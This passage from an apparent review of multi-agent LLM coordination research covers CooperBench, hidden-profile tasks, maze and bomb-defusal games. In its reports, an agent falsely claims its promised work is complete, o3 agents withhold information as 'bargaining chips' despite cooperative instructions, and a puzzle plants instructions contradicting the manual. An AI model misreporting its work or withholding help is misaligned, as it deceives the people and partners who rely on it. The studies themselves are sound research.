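Khatua and colleagues thought the causes needed more interpretation than a model could reliably provide, so they read 50 failed runs themselves. They attributed 21 (42%) to expectation, 16 (32%) to commitment and 13 (26%) to communication. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals for expectation (about 29% to 56%) and commitment (about 21% to 46%) overlap, so expectation may not be the most common cause. The close agreement between GPT-5 and the experts doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it concerns only the symptoms.

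They give an example of each cause:

- **Expectation.** One agent announced that it would insert a registry of filters at a particular place. Its partner had even said that it would call a function from this registry, but then wrote its own code as if the registry would not exist.
- **Commitment.** An agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that its work was complete. The check was missing from the merged code.
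- **Communication.** An agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

The causes do not follow directly from the symptoms. Khatua and colleagues attribute 32% of failures to commitment, but the symptoms they link to it, unverifiable claims and broken promises, are together the main symptom in only 8% of failures. Unless the 50 runs were unusual, many of the runs in which agents duplicated work or chose incompatible designs must therefore count as commitment failures.

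Their definition of an expectation failure is also narrow, covering only cases where one agent has clearly said what it is doing and the other acts as if that work were not happening. If Ana writes "press the button" because she forgets that Ben cannot see her wall, she is wrong about what he knows, but the scheme counts this as a communication failure. The 42% figure may therefore leave out some of the mistakes that shared puzzles are meant to reveal.

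Some apparent failures of expectation may have another cause. Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that training makes models less likely to rely on claims they cannot check. An agent told about a new function may look for it in its own copy of the code, find nothing and continue without it, even though it can still recall what its partner said. The logs alone cannot confirm this hypothesis.

### One exchange, two readings

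In the study's best-known example, one agent warned its partner not to add a certain section header together with the first agent's code, because this would create a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that code. The merge kept the partner's version, which contained a mistake and failed the tests. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), presents this as an agent acknowledging a warning and going ahead anyway.

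An agent may have duplicated its partner's work to avoid a merge conflict. The prompt told both agents that they must prevent conflicts, and identical text added in the same place merges without one. Agent 2 in the sorting example copied its partner's option for this reason. An agent that does this has paid attention to its partner's work, even if it copies it badly. Work overlap is the most common symptom, so it matters how often it arose this way.

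The prompt may also have contributed to repetition, since it required every agent to send a final summary of its work. Repetition cannot break a program by itself. At most, it uses up steps or hides a more important message, so the failed tests in a run with this label still need another explanation.

### From shared code to locked rooms

The coding tasks resemble the door puzzle in that each agent has private information and works where its partner cannot see it, and the team succeeds only if both parts are right. A reader can check the logs of either to see whether an agent sent the necessary fact, kept its promises and took account of what its partner had said.

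The percentages from the coding tasks do not apply to the puzzles, because the coding tasks can go wrong in many more ways. A single GPT-5 agent with all the information still failed more than half of them, whereas any working agent can press a red button. The coding tasks also lack joint necessity, because the rules allow one agent to send its partner the description of its feature, and the partner could then write both features. GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 28% of tasks without communicating, partly because some features do not clash.

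What an agent knows is easier to establish in the door puzzle than in coding tasks, because Ben has either received the word "red" or he hasn't. A coding agent may know that its partner is changing a function and still be wrong about a default value in it, as in the sorting example. It is then unclear whether the partner said too little or the agent assumed too much.

Broken promises are easier to notice in the puzzle than in the coding task. Ana can check whether Ben has pressed the right button by trying her door, and she can write to him again if it is still locked. The coding agents could not see each other's code before the merge, so a broken promise could stay hidden until the tests failed. Some of the 16 commitment failures may therefore be due as much to this isolation as to the agents' unreliability.

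### When everyone knows the wrong facts

Agents can also fail each other when their only task is to agree. In a hidden-profile task, the facts known to every group member favour one option, but the complete set of facts favours another.

Suppose four agents must choose between two flats. All of them know three advantages of flat A. Flat B has four advantages, but each agent knows only one, and each knows a different one. Flat A therefore looks better to every agent, although B has more advantages. If two agents share their facts, nobody yet knows more advantages of B than of A. If three do, only the fourth agent can tell that B is better, because it also knows the advantage it hasn't shared.

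People find such tasks hard. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups talked much more about facts they had in common than about facts only one member knew, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everybody had all the facts. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), GPT-4.1 chose correctly 73.3% of the time with all the facts, but 0.8% of the time with one agent's share of them, before any discussion. For people, the figures were 60.4% and 12.5%. In discussion, the GPT-4.1 agents concentrated on what they all knew and did little to bring out the rest.

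The group decisions that Anthropic studied, described earlier, were also hidden-profile tasks. Mythos 5 groups usually voted for the right option, and the other models' groups usually did not. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right, so they were not hard to weigh.

One cannot tell from the votes what the groups did wrong. An agent may have kept its fact to itself because it wrongly assumed the others knew it, or because it didn't see that the fact was decisive. It may have mentioned the fact once and given up when the others disagreed. The others may also have heard it and not believed it. Only the first of these is clearly an expectation failure, and in a log it would look the same as silence for any other reason.

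An agent can have good reason to disbelieve a report. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose between options such as travel routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the weakest models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An agent that believed every claim made by only one source would be more open to an unshared fact in a hidden-profile task but would do badly here. Mythos 5 did well at both, so greater trust alone cannot explain its lead.

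Anthropic's hypothesis about what makes agents coordinate well comes from an experiment in which agents with incompatible goals often escalated their conflict instead of settling it. Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model consistently considers others' mental models, predicts their reactions and uses those predictions in its own decisions, and partly on its judgement about when to stop and defer to a human. The models compared also differ in many other ways, so the evidence cannot separate these abilities from general skill. The hidden-profile results are consistent with the hypothesis but do not test it.

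### From a log to an expectation

Khatua and colleagues inferred the causes of failure from messages, merged code and symptom labels. Messages record what an agent told its partner, which may differ from what it believed. Ana could write "I know you can't see my wall" out of politeness and then act as if Ben could see it.

Riemer and colleagues pointed out that a model's explanations can have little to do with how it reached its answer, so an agent's private reasoning is not conclusive evidence of an expectation failure. If Ana's reasoning contains the sentence "Ben already knows the colour", an expectation failure becomes more likely, but she may have written the sentence to justify a walk to the door that she would have taken anyway. If her reasoning never mentions Ben, she may have ignored him or taken account of him without writing it down.

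Readers of failed runs also know the outcome, which makes an unanswered question or a vague message look important. To find out whether it mattered, they would need to know how often the same thing happens in successful runs. If agents repeated themselves in 15% of failures and 15% of successes, repetition would not explain the failures. The symptom table covers only failures. Khatua and colleagues did look for helpful behaviour in successful runs, and found some pairs that divided the code line by line or offered each other two complete plans to choose from. They report that such behaviour was rare, and largely absent from failures.

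When several causes fit the same run, a reader who has to choose one must decide how to handle the overlap. In the sorting example, the agents never settled the default value, which suggests a communication failure. But Agent 1 also received a message with the wrong value and carried on as if its partner's code matched its own, which suggests an expectation failure. Anthropic describes a similar case in which there was no conversation for a reader to interpret. Of 30 identical agents that started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. None had announced the name in time, and none had foreseen that the others would choose it too.

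The categories have changed. In the summary of the later version of CooperBench, Khatua and colleagues group broken commitments and wrong expectations as one kind of failure and add trouble with version-control tools as another. Mediratta and colleagues found agents that raised the right topics but read messages too late or not at all. These agents lacked facts that their partners had sent, so the failure fits neither "never sent" nor "heard and ignored". It could not happen in the original CooperBench, where the software put every message into the partner's prompt. Juneja and colleagues used categories for failed household tasks that divide the same range of failures in yet another way.

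Finally, some failures may not involve the partner at all. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) excluded 183 of the 652 CooperBench tasks as broken when they tested their own system. If no pair could have solved those tasks, they would account for about two-fifths of GPT-5's failures in pairs, and any coordination problem found in those runs would not explain the failure. Khatua and colleagues tried to avoid attributing failures to coordination by mistake. Under their rules, a symptom requires explicit evidence from the conversation, and a failure counts as an ordinary coding error if the only evidence is in the code. Yet one of their published examples is a run in which the agents exchanged no messages.

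CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) uses a stricter rule, attributing a failure to coordination only when a lone agent can write a feature and the team breaks it. By this rule, coordination caused losses in 7 of 28 pairs when the agents worked in parallel. A language model that read five other failed runs attributed four of them to features the agents had left unfinished. An unfinished feature can still be an expectation failure if each agent expected the other to write the missing part, but the code alone doesn't show whether that happened.

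## Separating missing expectation from lack of ability or willingness

The log of one game rarely shows why Ana and Ben failed. Ana may be unable to do the task, unwilling to help, or wrong about what Ben knows or will do. Experimenters can learn more by changing one part of the puzzle, running many more games and comparing the scores.

### Four controls for the door puzzle

- **Solo baseline.** One agent sees both walls and can press the buttons in both rooms.
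- **Full-information baseline.** Ana and Ben both know both colours from the start, but each can still press only in their own room. The trial runs of EnactToM, in which agents shared all their secrets, are a test of this kind.
- **Scripted partner.** A short program replaces Ben. It immediately sends the colour on its wall, presses whatever colour Ana names, and guesses on the last turn if she has named none.
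- **Partner swap.** A different language model replaces Ben, while Ana's model, the rules and the prompts stay the same.

Suppose a model gets the following scores, which are invented, in 100 games per condition:

| Condition (invented scores) | Games in which both doors open |
|---|---|
| One agent controls both rooms | 95% |
| Two copies, both told both colours | 90% |
| Two copies with private information | 40% |
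| One copy with a scripted partner | 85% |

The solo score shows that the model understands the buttons and colours, so few of the failures can be due to a basic lack of ability. The score is five points lower in the full-information games, where two agents must act but have nothing to tell each other. This loss could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 12 points.

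The fall from 90% to 40% must come from the need to exchange information, because nothing else changed. We can't tell from these two scores how the exchange failed. Ana may have kept her colour to herself, written "press the button", or misread Ben's message.

Ana and the scripted partner win 85% of their games. If she never named her colour, the program would have to guess, and the team would win at most a third of the time. She must therefore usually name her colour and use the one she receives, so she is evidently able and willing to help, at least when her partner writes first.

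If each copy independently did its part 85% of the time, the pair would win 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% of their games. They win only 40%, so the copies probably hinder each other. Perhaps each waits for the other to write first, which can't happen with the program. The experimenter could test this by making the program stay silent until Ana writes. If her score then falls sharply, she was relying on Ben to start, which is a failure of expectation. If it stays near 85%, the copies may do worse together because their messages are less clear than the program's.

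Now suppose Ana's model scores 40% when a copy of itself plays Ben, but 80% when a different model does. The 40% is then not a fixed limit, because Ana's model can succeed with a language model as its partner. But the improvement may be due to the new Ben, for instance because he asks for Ana's colour whenever she forgets to send it.

If the score with the scripted partner were also 40%, Ana's own behaviour would explain most of the failures, and the experimenter would have to find out why she doesn't share her colour. Telling her that Ben cannot see her wall would help if she had misjudged what he knows, and paying her for each colour she sends would help if she saw no reason to share it.

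### Half a maze each

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, Conference on Language Modeling 2026; first released November 2025) compared solo and paired play for 32 models. The task is a maze on a six-by-six grid, with a route of seven to nine steps on average. Each agent's map hides about half the cells, but the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents can write whatever they like for up to 50 turns. They share one position and move one step at a time, only when both agree. Stepping into a wall ends the game.

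In the first of two solo baselines, a single agent gets the complete map. In the second, it gets both half-maps, which tests whether a model can combine the halves at all.

Grading is difficult because the agents can describe their moves in any way, such as "down" or "(2,1)". GPT-4.1 reads each conversation and extracts the route the agents agreed on. Ordinary software then checks that route against the real maze under many interpretations of the coordinates and uses the most favourable one. The main score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance still left to the goal. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

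About half the models were nearly perfect alone with the complete map. Around a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, and almost all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. The table shows results for some of these pairs.

| Model, paired with its own copy | Average score | Mazes solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 84 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.90 | 82 |
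| o3 | 0.88 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23 |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 5 |

The average score can make a pair look better than it is. GPT-4.1 mini's pairs averaged 0.39 but solved only one maze in a hundred, even though the model could solve mazes alone.

Grading errors are too small to explain the gap. When o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded a sample of paired games, at least one of them disagreed with 29% of the successes that GPT-4.1 had recorded and 5% of the failures. Taking a majority vote hardly changed the average score. GPT-5's few recorded failures were software errors, because the program could not read coordinates written as "r1c2", the form GPT-5 used.

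In one game between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent wrote coordinates with the row first, while its partner put the column first. Neither noticed the mismatch because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) read the same in either order. Each had assumed that its partner used the same order as it did.

The stronger models made such mistakes less likely. In its first message, o3 explained its coordinates, listed every cell on its map and asked for the missing ones. GPT-4.1 mini explained the symbols and asked only what its partner could see near the start. Across 53 pairings, agents that did more to agree on terms and combine their maps scored better (a correlation of 0.69). The link remained after Davidson and colleagues controlled for factors such as model strength, but they caution that this doesn't prove that agreeing on terms caused the better scores.

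They did not test pairs in which both agents had the complete map. The gap therefore combines the difficulty of sharing information with the difficulty of agreeing on every step, and agreeing might still be difficult even if neither agent had information the other lacked.

### Letting a stronger agent begin

A model's result can depend heavily on its partner. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 23% of mazes with a copy of itself but 82% when paired with Grok 3 Mini, which wrote first, so lack of ability cannot explain the 23%. Some pairs of Sonnet copies kept asking each other to confirm the move they had just made. Others split up to explore separately, which the grading software counted as a failure, so part of Sonnet's low score may come from the grading.

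Which model speaks first also matters. Pairs of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini solved 52% of mazes when o3 began and 31% when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one game, GPT-4.1 mini opened by proposing a single step, and o3 followed that style, discussing the next few cells instead of describing its whole map.

Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the opening message before a weaker model replaced it. This greatly improved the scores of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The opening could not contain the full solution, because o3 had seen only half the maze. When o3 instead replaced one of two weak agents partway through a conversation, it helped less the later it joined.

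The weaker models could evidently follow a clear coordinate system that they would not have set up themselves. But o3's opening also listed half the map, which GPT-4.1 mini tended not to share, so the improvement may come from the extra facts as much as from the clear coordinates. A scripted opening that only explained the coordinates would separate the two effects.

### When helping is free

Ana could also know exactly what Ben needs and still not send it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (ICML 2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut looked for such unwillingness in a game where helping has no downside for the helper.

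Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds, each starting with different pieces of information from a set of 100. Each agent always has two tasks, each needing four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents may request, send and submit as much as they like in each round, and a sender keeps its own copy. A completed task adds $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submits it, while sending a piece earns nothing. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the total revenue and to cooperate.

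A program that always requests, sends and submits without delay completes about 204 tasks, which serves as the maximum. To find out why models fall short of it, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time:

- **Automated requests.** The software asks for every missing piece, and the models decide whether to send it. A low score suggests unwillingness.
- **Automated replies.** The software truthfully answers every request, and the models decide what to ask for and when to submit. A low score suggests incompetence.

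The table shows each model's score as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Normal game | Automated requests | Automated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
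| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

When replies were guaranteed, o3 could do the work almost perfectly, but it did very badly when requests were automated. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at requesting and submitting, and GPT-4.1 mini was poor at everything.

Even partial withholding makes an agent much less likely to get every piece it needs. The model o3 answered about 62% of the automated requests. If an agent lacks four pieces and each request has a 62% chance of an answer, it will get all four on the first attempt only 15% of the time.

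The agents also recorded private thoughts, and 39% of o3's contained language about withholding or bargaining, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market.

Some of this apparent unwillingness may be a misunderstanding. Another o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", as if sending a piece meant losing it. The example prompt that Yadav and colleagues published tells agents to "transfer" information and never says that the sender keeps a copy. An agent could discover this by checking its own list after sending something, but until then it might believe that helping others means giving up information.

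Unwillingness does not easily explain the results for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the software took over the requests, though better requests should not make a team do worse. In the normal game, it answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its thoughts mentioned withholding or bargaining. With automated requests, it submitted 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95%, so the automated condition tests more than willingness. The large number of incoming requests may have distracted it from its own tasks.

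Across eight models, all from 2025, Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general capability and performance in the game (0.16). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction.

### Clear instructions and small rewards

Yadav and colleagues then tried two remedies in the normal game. One was a set of three instructions: request everything you need, send what others request, and submit each task as soon as you can. The other was a reward of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task. These scores are also percentages of the maximum:

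| Model | Normal game | With instructions | With reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 68.5 | 61.7 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 63.1 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 81.6 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 76.9 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 36.8 | 33.4 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 30.8 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

Instructions turn a general goal into definite steps, which helps a model that tries to cooperate but asks for too little or submits too late. With instructions, DeepSeek-R1, which had fallen short in both automated conditions, rose from 46% to 82%. A reward gives an agent that pursues its own revenue a reason to share, and o3 benefited far more from it than from instructions.

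The two remedies, instructions and a reward, do not cleanly separate the causes. Yadav and colleagues classify GPT-5 mini as unwilling, yet it improved more with instructions than with the reward. One instruction is to send what others request, so it addresses unwillingness too. Offering a reward also signals that sharing is important, and an agent might respond more to that signal than to the money. Telling agents that sharing matters, without paying them, would show how much the money adds.

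The normal prompt may encourage rivalry because it lists every agent's revenue. When Yadav and colleagues hid this list, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 39% to 57%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 65% to 55%. They also hid public system messages and the agents' earlier private thoughts, so hiding the list alone may not explain either change.

### Extra messages and context

Solo baselines may be unfair to pairs. A lone agent reads one prompt and answers it, while each member of a pair must also follow a growing conversation and deal with its partner's mistakes. Paired agents might therefore do worse even if they judged each other perfectly.

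Davidson and colleagues answer part of this objection. Their agents usually finished within 20 to 40 messages, and the median message was under 100 tokens, so a typical conversation had no more than about 4,000 tokens. That is well within these models' context limits. Few failed games reached the 50-turn limit.

Besides the difference in length, the lone agent planned its whole route at once and could review it before submitting, while the pair had to agree on each step, so small error rates could compound. A fairer solo baseline would give one agent both half-maps and make it move one step per turn, without letting it revise the route at the end.

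Extra messages can do harm. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built problems from legal, financial, medical and software documents and identified the facts needed to solve each one. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were divided among a team than when one model had them all. It fell another 19.9 points when the team had to find the facts in the documents. Having to find the facts adds a problem of ability, since an agent cannot share a fact it has overlooked.

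In one experiment with 44 legal problems, some team members had documents but none of the necessary facts. The agent making the final decision read everybody's messages and was right 21.2% of the time. When Park and colleagues removed the messages from members without necessary facts and had the agent decide again, it was right 68.9% of the time. The useful messages were identical in both cases, so the extra messages caused the lower accuracy.

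This method, which changes a finished conversation and repeats only the last decision, is one way to measure how much additional text hurts performance. Another is to keep the conversation but give both agents all the information at the start. In the door puzzle, Ana and Ben would both know both colours but would still have to exchange as many messages as before. If they did well, the extra messages could not explain why they fail when each has private information.

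A third option is to fix the total amount of text agents can exchange and vary the number of turns it is divided into, as *MT-PingEval* (2026) does. The models generally did no better with more turns, and often did worse, which the size of the text budget cannot explain. In one of the games, which involved guessing images, people were more accurate than the models and used far fewer tokens.

An experimenter should also check that the receiving agent has enough tokens for reasoning. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, one message contained a complete table of 1,024 entries, but the model reading it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. With eight times as many reasoning tokens, it answered all 25. The message had contained everything the model needed, so the three errors did not come from what either agent expected of the other.

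A newer study of the maze task illustrates both problems. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of mazes alone with the complete map. Two copies, each with half the map, solved almost none when they exchanged full responses. They did better when they exchanged only the probability that each possible move was right, which a small program had first corrected using the results of earlier mazes.

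For GPT-5.4 nano, the correction may have mostly improved navigation rather than communication. The correct move in these mazes was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that changed the message only when the model favoured up or left, replacing its probabilities with an even split between down and right. The rule worked about as well as the correction, even though it used no information about the partner.

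## Protocols and checks that reduce the need to anticipate

Ana and Ben can get out without modeling each other if both follow a good protocol, a set of rules for who sends what and when.

### Four rules for two rooms

Suppose a message sent on one turn always arrives on the next, and the designer puts these rules in both prompts:

1. On turn 1, write "My door needs" and the colour on your wall.
2. On turn 2, write "Your door needs" and the colour you have received.
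3. On turn 3, if your partner repeated the wrong colour, send yours again.
4. On turn 4, press the colour your partner last gave for its own door.

If Ben misreads Ana's "red" as "green", he repeats "green" on turn 2. Ana sees the mistake on turn 3 and sends "red" again, and Ben presses red on turn 4.

| Earlier failure | With the protocol |
|---|---|
| Ana writes "press the button" | Rule 1 makes her name a colour |
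| Each waits for the other to write first | Both write on turn 1 |
| Ben misreads the colour | His repetition reveals it before he uses his only press |
| Ana doesn't know when Ben will press | Rule 4 fixes the turn |
| Ben promises to press and never does | Can still happen |
| Ben follows a different protocol | Can still happen |

The protocol's designer has already anticipated what each agent will need and when, so the agents only have to follow the rules.

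The last row is a problem even if Ben's protocol is good. Suppose he has learned to ask for what he needs and to answer questions, but never to volunteer anything. Two agents like this would both get out. When paired with Ana, he receives "red" and frees her, but she has no rule for asking questions, so he never sends his own colour and she has to guess it. And if Ana shortened her repetition to "blue", a partner who didn't know rule 2 might take it for a correction and press blue.

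A protocol also fits only the puzzle it was written for. In the version where Ana's one message can name only one of ten colours, rule 1 would make her send a colour before she knew which one Ben needed.

Coding agents show the same limits. In CooperBench, where two agents add features to one project, Khatua and colleagues found merge conflicts in 29.4% of runs that opened with a message about a plan, compared with 51.5% of the others. Having fewer conflicts did not lead to more completed tasks. They think this is because the agents agreed on who would edit which lines, while success also depended on what the code had to do.

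Software can at least make an agreement explicit. In *GenCoord* (2026), two agents discuss their work freely but put each proposed division of tasks inside a fixed marker, and the partner accepts it with another marker. A controller checks both. In the door puzzle, the harness could then press the agreed button itself, so Ben could not forget to press it.

### Asking, telling and checking

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, varied what agents were allowed to say. Two agents sit on opposite sides of a table with a bin at each corner. They must put every object in the right bin, but each can reach only the middle of the table and the two bins on its own side. One clue gives the exact place of an object, and the rest describe pairs of objects, for example that the bear and the car belong in the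 same bin. Each agent has some of the clues and doesn't know which ones its partner has. A turn allows one move, such as placing an object, sharing a clue or asking about an object, and the pair has 30 moves.

Peng and colleagues trained three small models on example games for each of four communication conditions and tested them on 300 new games. Depending on the condition, agents could both ask and tell, only tell, ask and answer but not volunteer a clue, or not communicate at all.

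They also added a check on actions. The model proposes four actions, and ordinary software chooses the first that passes. The software rejects impossible moves, messages that repeat known clues, and placements that conflict with what the agent could work out. For instance, if the bear and the car belong in the same row, and so do the car and the cup, the software infers that the bear and the cup do too.

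The table shows the percentage of games solved by pairs of Llama 3.1 8B agents.

| What both agents could do | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and tell | 58.7 | 89.3 |
| Ask and answer only | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Tell only | 37.0 | 65.3 |
| Neither, with written reasoning | 38.3 | 54.3 |
| Neither, without written reasoning | 84.7 | 94.3 |

The agents in the first three rows also wrote out their reasoning. The most successful agents neither communicated nor reasoned in writing. They could succeed by trying one bin after another, because the game blocks a wrong placement and lets the agent try again. Ana and Ben could do the same if they had unlimited presses. The silent agents still often failed to follow the clues. About 30% of their placements were wrong even though they had enough information to get them right, compared with 38% for agents that could ask and tell.

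Most of the check's benefit came from drawing conclusions from the clues. For agents that could ask and tell, a simpler check for impossible moves raised success from 58.7% to 65.7%, and a check for pointless messages raised it to 65.0%. The full check, which adds this reasoning, raised it to 89.3%. The message check models the partner a little, because it tracks what the agents have already told each other. Without any check, 60% of the clues that agents able to ask and tell shared repeated something one of them had already said, compared with 79% for agents that could only tell.

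Agents did worse when paired with an agent that followed different rules. With the full check, an agent that could only tell and one that could only ask and answer solved 41.0% of games together, fewer than either kind solved with a copy of itself. The first agent never asked, so the second was never allowed to share its clues, which is the same mismatch that left Ben stuck.

Peng and colleagues then had 30 people each play 12 games with the checked agents. People solved 92.2% of games with the agents that could ask and tell and 91.1% with the silent ones, using about 19 moves with either. The silent agents made nearly twice as many placements that the game refused (3.6 per game against 1.9). People still wrote to the silent agents about three times per game, although they never got an answer.

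Participants found the silent agents the most confusing and the agents that could both ask and tell the least confusing (p = 0.045). They also rated the information from the agents that could do both as more useful (p = 0.020). These p-values are modest evidence because the study compared four kinds of agent on three questions. Peng and colleagues describe the result as lower trust in silent agents, but they asked participants about usefulness, responsiveness and confusion, not directly about trust.

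People did worst with agents that could only tell, solving 77.8% of games. Peng and colleagues suggest that useful telling is harder to learn because an agent must work out what its partner already knows. To ask, it only needs to notice what it doesn't know.

### Teams that have to invent a code

Peng and colleagues gave their agents a ready-made way to communicate. Li, An and Du (2026), in *Sanzaru*, tested whether agents can create one. Three agents must defuse a bomb, and each has a different limitation, after which the game names it:

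- **Deaf** sees the bomb and can speak and gesture, but hears nothing.
- **Mute** has the manual and can hear, but can communicate only by gesture.
- **Blind** can touch the bomb and cut its wires, and can hear and speak, but sees no colours or gestures.

In the simplest puzzle, Deaf says that the bomb's light is green. Mute looks up green in the manual and finds that the team must cut the red wire. Mute has to tell Deaf this using 42 hand symbols that have no agreed meaning. Deaf can see that the red wire is number 3, and tells Blind to cut it. The team loses if it makes one wrong cut or runs out of rounds. The agents do not know the round limit, which is between 8 and 24.

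Every agent's prompt describes what the others can perceive and do, so the agents have to account for one another's limits when they act but don't have to discover them.

Li and colleagues ran 216 games with each of seven models, with all three agents in a team using the same model.

| Model | Reasoning before answering | Bombs defused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | 86.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 62.5 |
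| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | No | 49.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 29.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | No | 20.4 |

The ranking depends partly on the settings. Li and colleagues switched off reasoning for three models to save money. When they let Qwen 3.8 Flash reason without a limit, its score rose from 20.4% to 59.7%. Luck also matters. In the simplest puzzle, which has three wires, an agent that cut one at random would be right a third of the time. Every model did better than that, scoring from 56% to 100%.

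The puzzles come in seven families, each with its own difficulty. Li and colleagues also measured a solo baseline for GPT-5.6 Luna. The family averages below are calculated from their published scores.

| Family | Main difficulty | Average of seven models (%) | GPT-5.6 Luna, team (%) | GPT-5.6 Luna, alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Passing facts along the chain | 64.8 | 60.0 | 91.1 |
| Carving | Describing a mark that has no name | 45.2 | 44.4 | 100.0 |
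| Flashing Light | The light changes every round | 26.4 | 11.1 | 100.0 |
| Flashback | Early flashes drop out of the agents' history | 29.1 | 33.3 | 40.7 |
| Shuffle Wires | Wires change places after each cut | 71.4 | 81.5 | 92.6 |
| Haystack | Many irrelevant and dangerous parts | 45.0 | 29.6 | 100.0 |
| Bait | The bomb carries instructions that contradict the manual | 64.5 | 33.3 | 100.0 |
| All | | 49.0 | 40.7 | 89.8 |

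Flashback was hard even for one agent, so a team's low score there is weak evidence about cooperation. Flashing Light comes closest to testing anticipation. The right wire depends on the light's colour at the moment of the cut, so the team must choose a wire for the round in which Blind will act, whereas a single agent can look and cut at once. In 107 of the 232 games teams lost in this family, Blind made an out-of-date cut. But the light repeats a fixed cycle and the agents always act in the same order, so a good rule about timing could replace much of the anticipation in this family too.

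Some teams invented codes, and a common one used the number of raised fingers to give the position of the wire. Repeating a symbol also worked for numbers, and even Blind could read it by counting the blanks it receives in place of symbols. A simpler code had only signs for "yes" and "no", so Deaf had to suggest one wire per round, and teams that used it sometimes ran out of time.

In one game, Mute used Morse code without prior agreement, and Deaf recognised it. Both already knew Morse from training. In another game, Mute correctly encoded the whole manual in 21 gestures but explained the code only in its private reasoning. Deaf read the gestures as coordinates in a grid of letters, decoded them as "THE", and asked for more letters until time ran out.

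Three copies of Claude Opus 5 sorted the 771 lost games by cause, and a fourth copy settled most of the disagreements under human review. They attributed about 60% of losses to communication, including missing codes, misread codes and facts that went to the wrong teammate. They also found that in 74% of losses an agent had acted on a guess about what a teammate meant, and in 67% an agent had relied on a teammate to perceive or do something that teammate couldn't. Nobody counted these mistakes in the games that teams won, so it is unclear how much they mattered. The simulator did count messages sent through a channel the recipient could not use, such as speaking to Deaf, which occurred in 19% of losses and 11% of wins.

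A ready-made procedure made GPT-5.6 Luna's teams worse at defusing bombs. They defused 40.7% with no hints, but 20.8% with a "playbook" that listed who could reach whom and required Deaf to set up a code before anyone did anything else. With the playbook, they lost fewer games through wrong actions (37 instead of 62) but many more by running out of time (134 instead of 66). The playbook started with signs for "yes", "no", "hold" and "done", which may have led teams towards the slow method of testing one wire per round. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the playbook was poor or whether Luna handles any prescribed procedure badly.

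### Reading messages before placing an order

Software can enforce a rule that agents might otherwise ignore. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with agents that share something but serve different users. Each agent has its own user's goal and the group has no built-in common goal, so these agents are not partners in the sense used so far.

In one of the four environments, groups of 4, 8 or 16 personal assistants arrange a shared food order, restaurant reservation or trip. One user makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and a run succeeds if the final order or booking meets that request. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone succeeded in 88% of runs, while teams with one agent per user succeeded in 44%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%.

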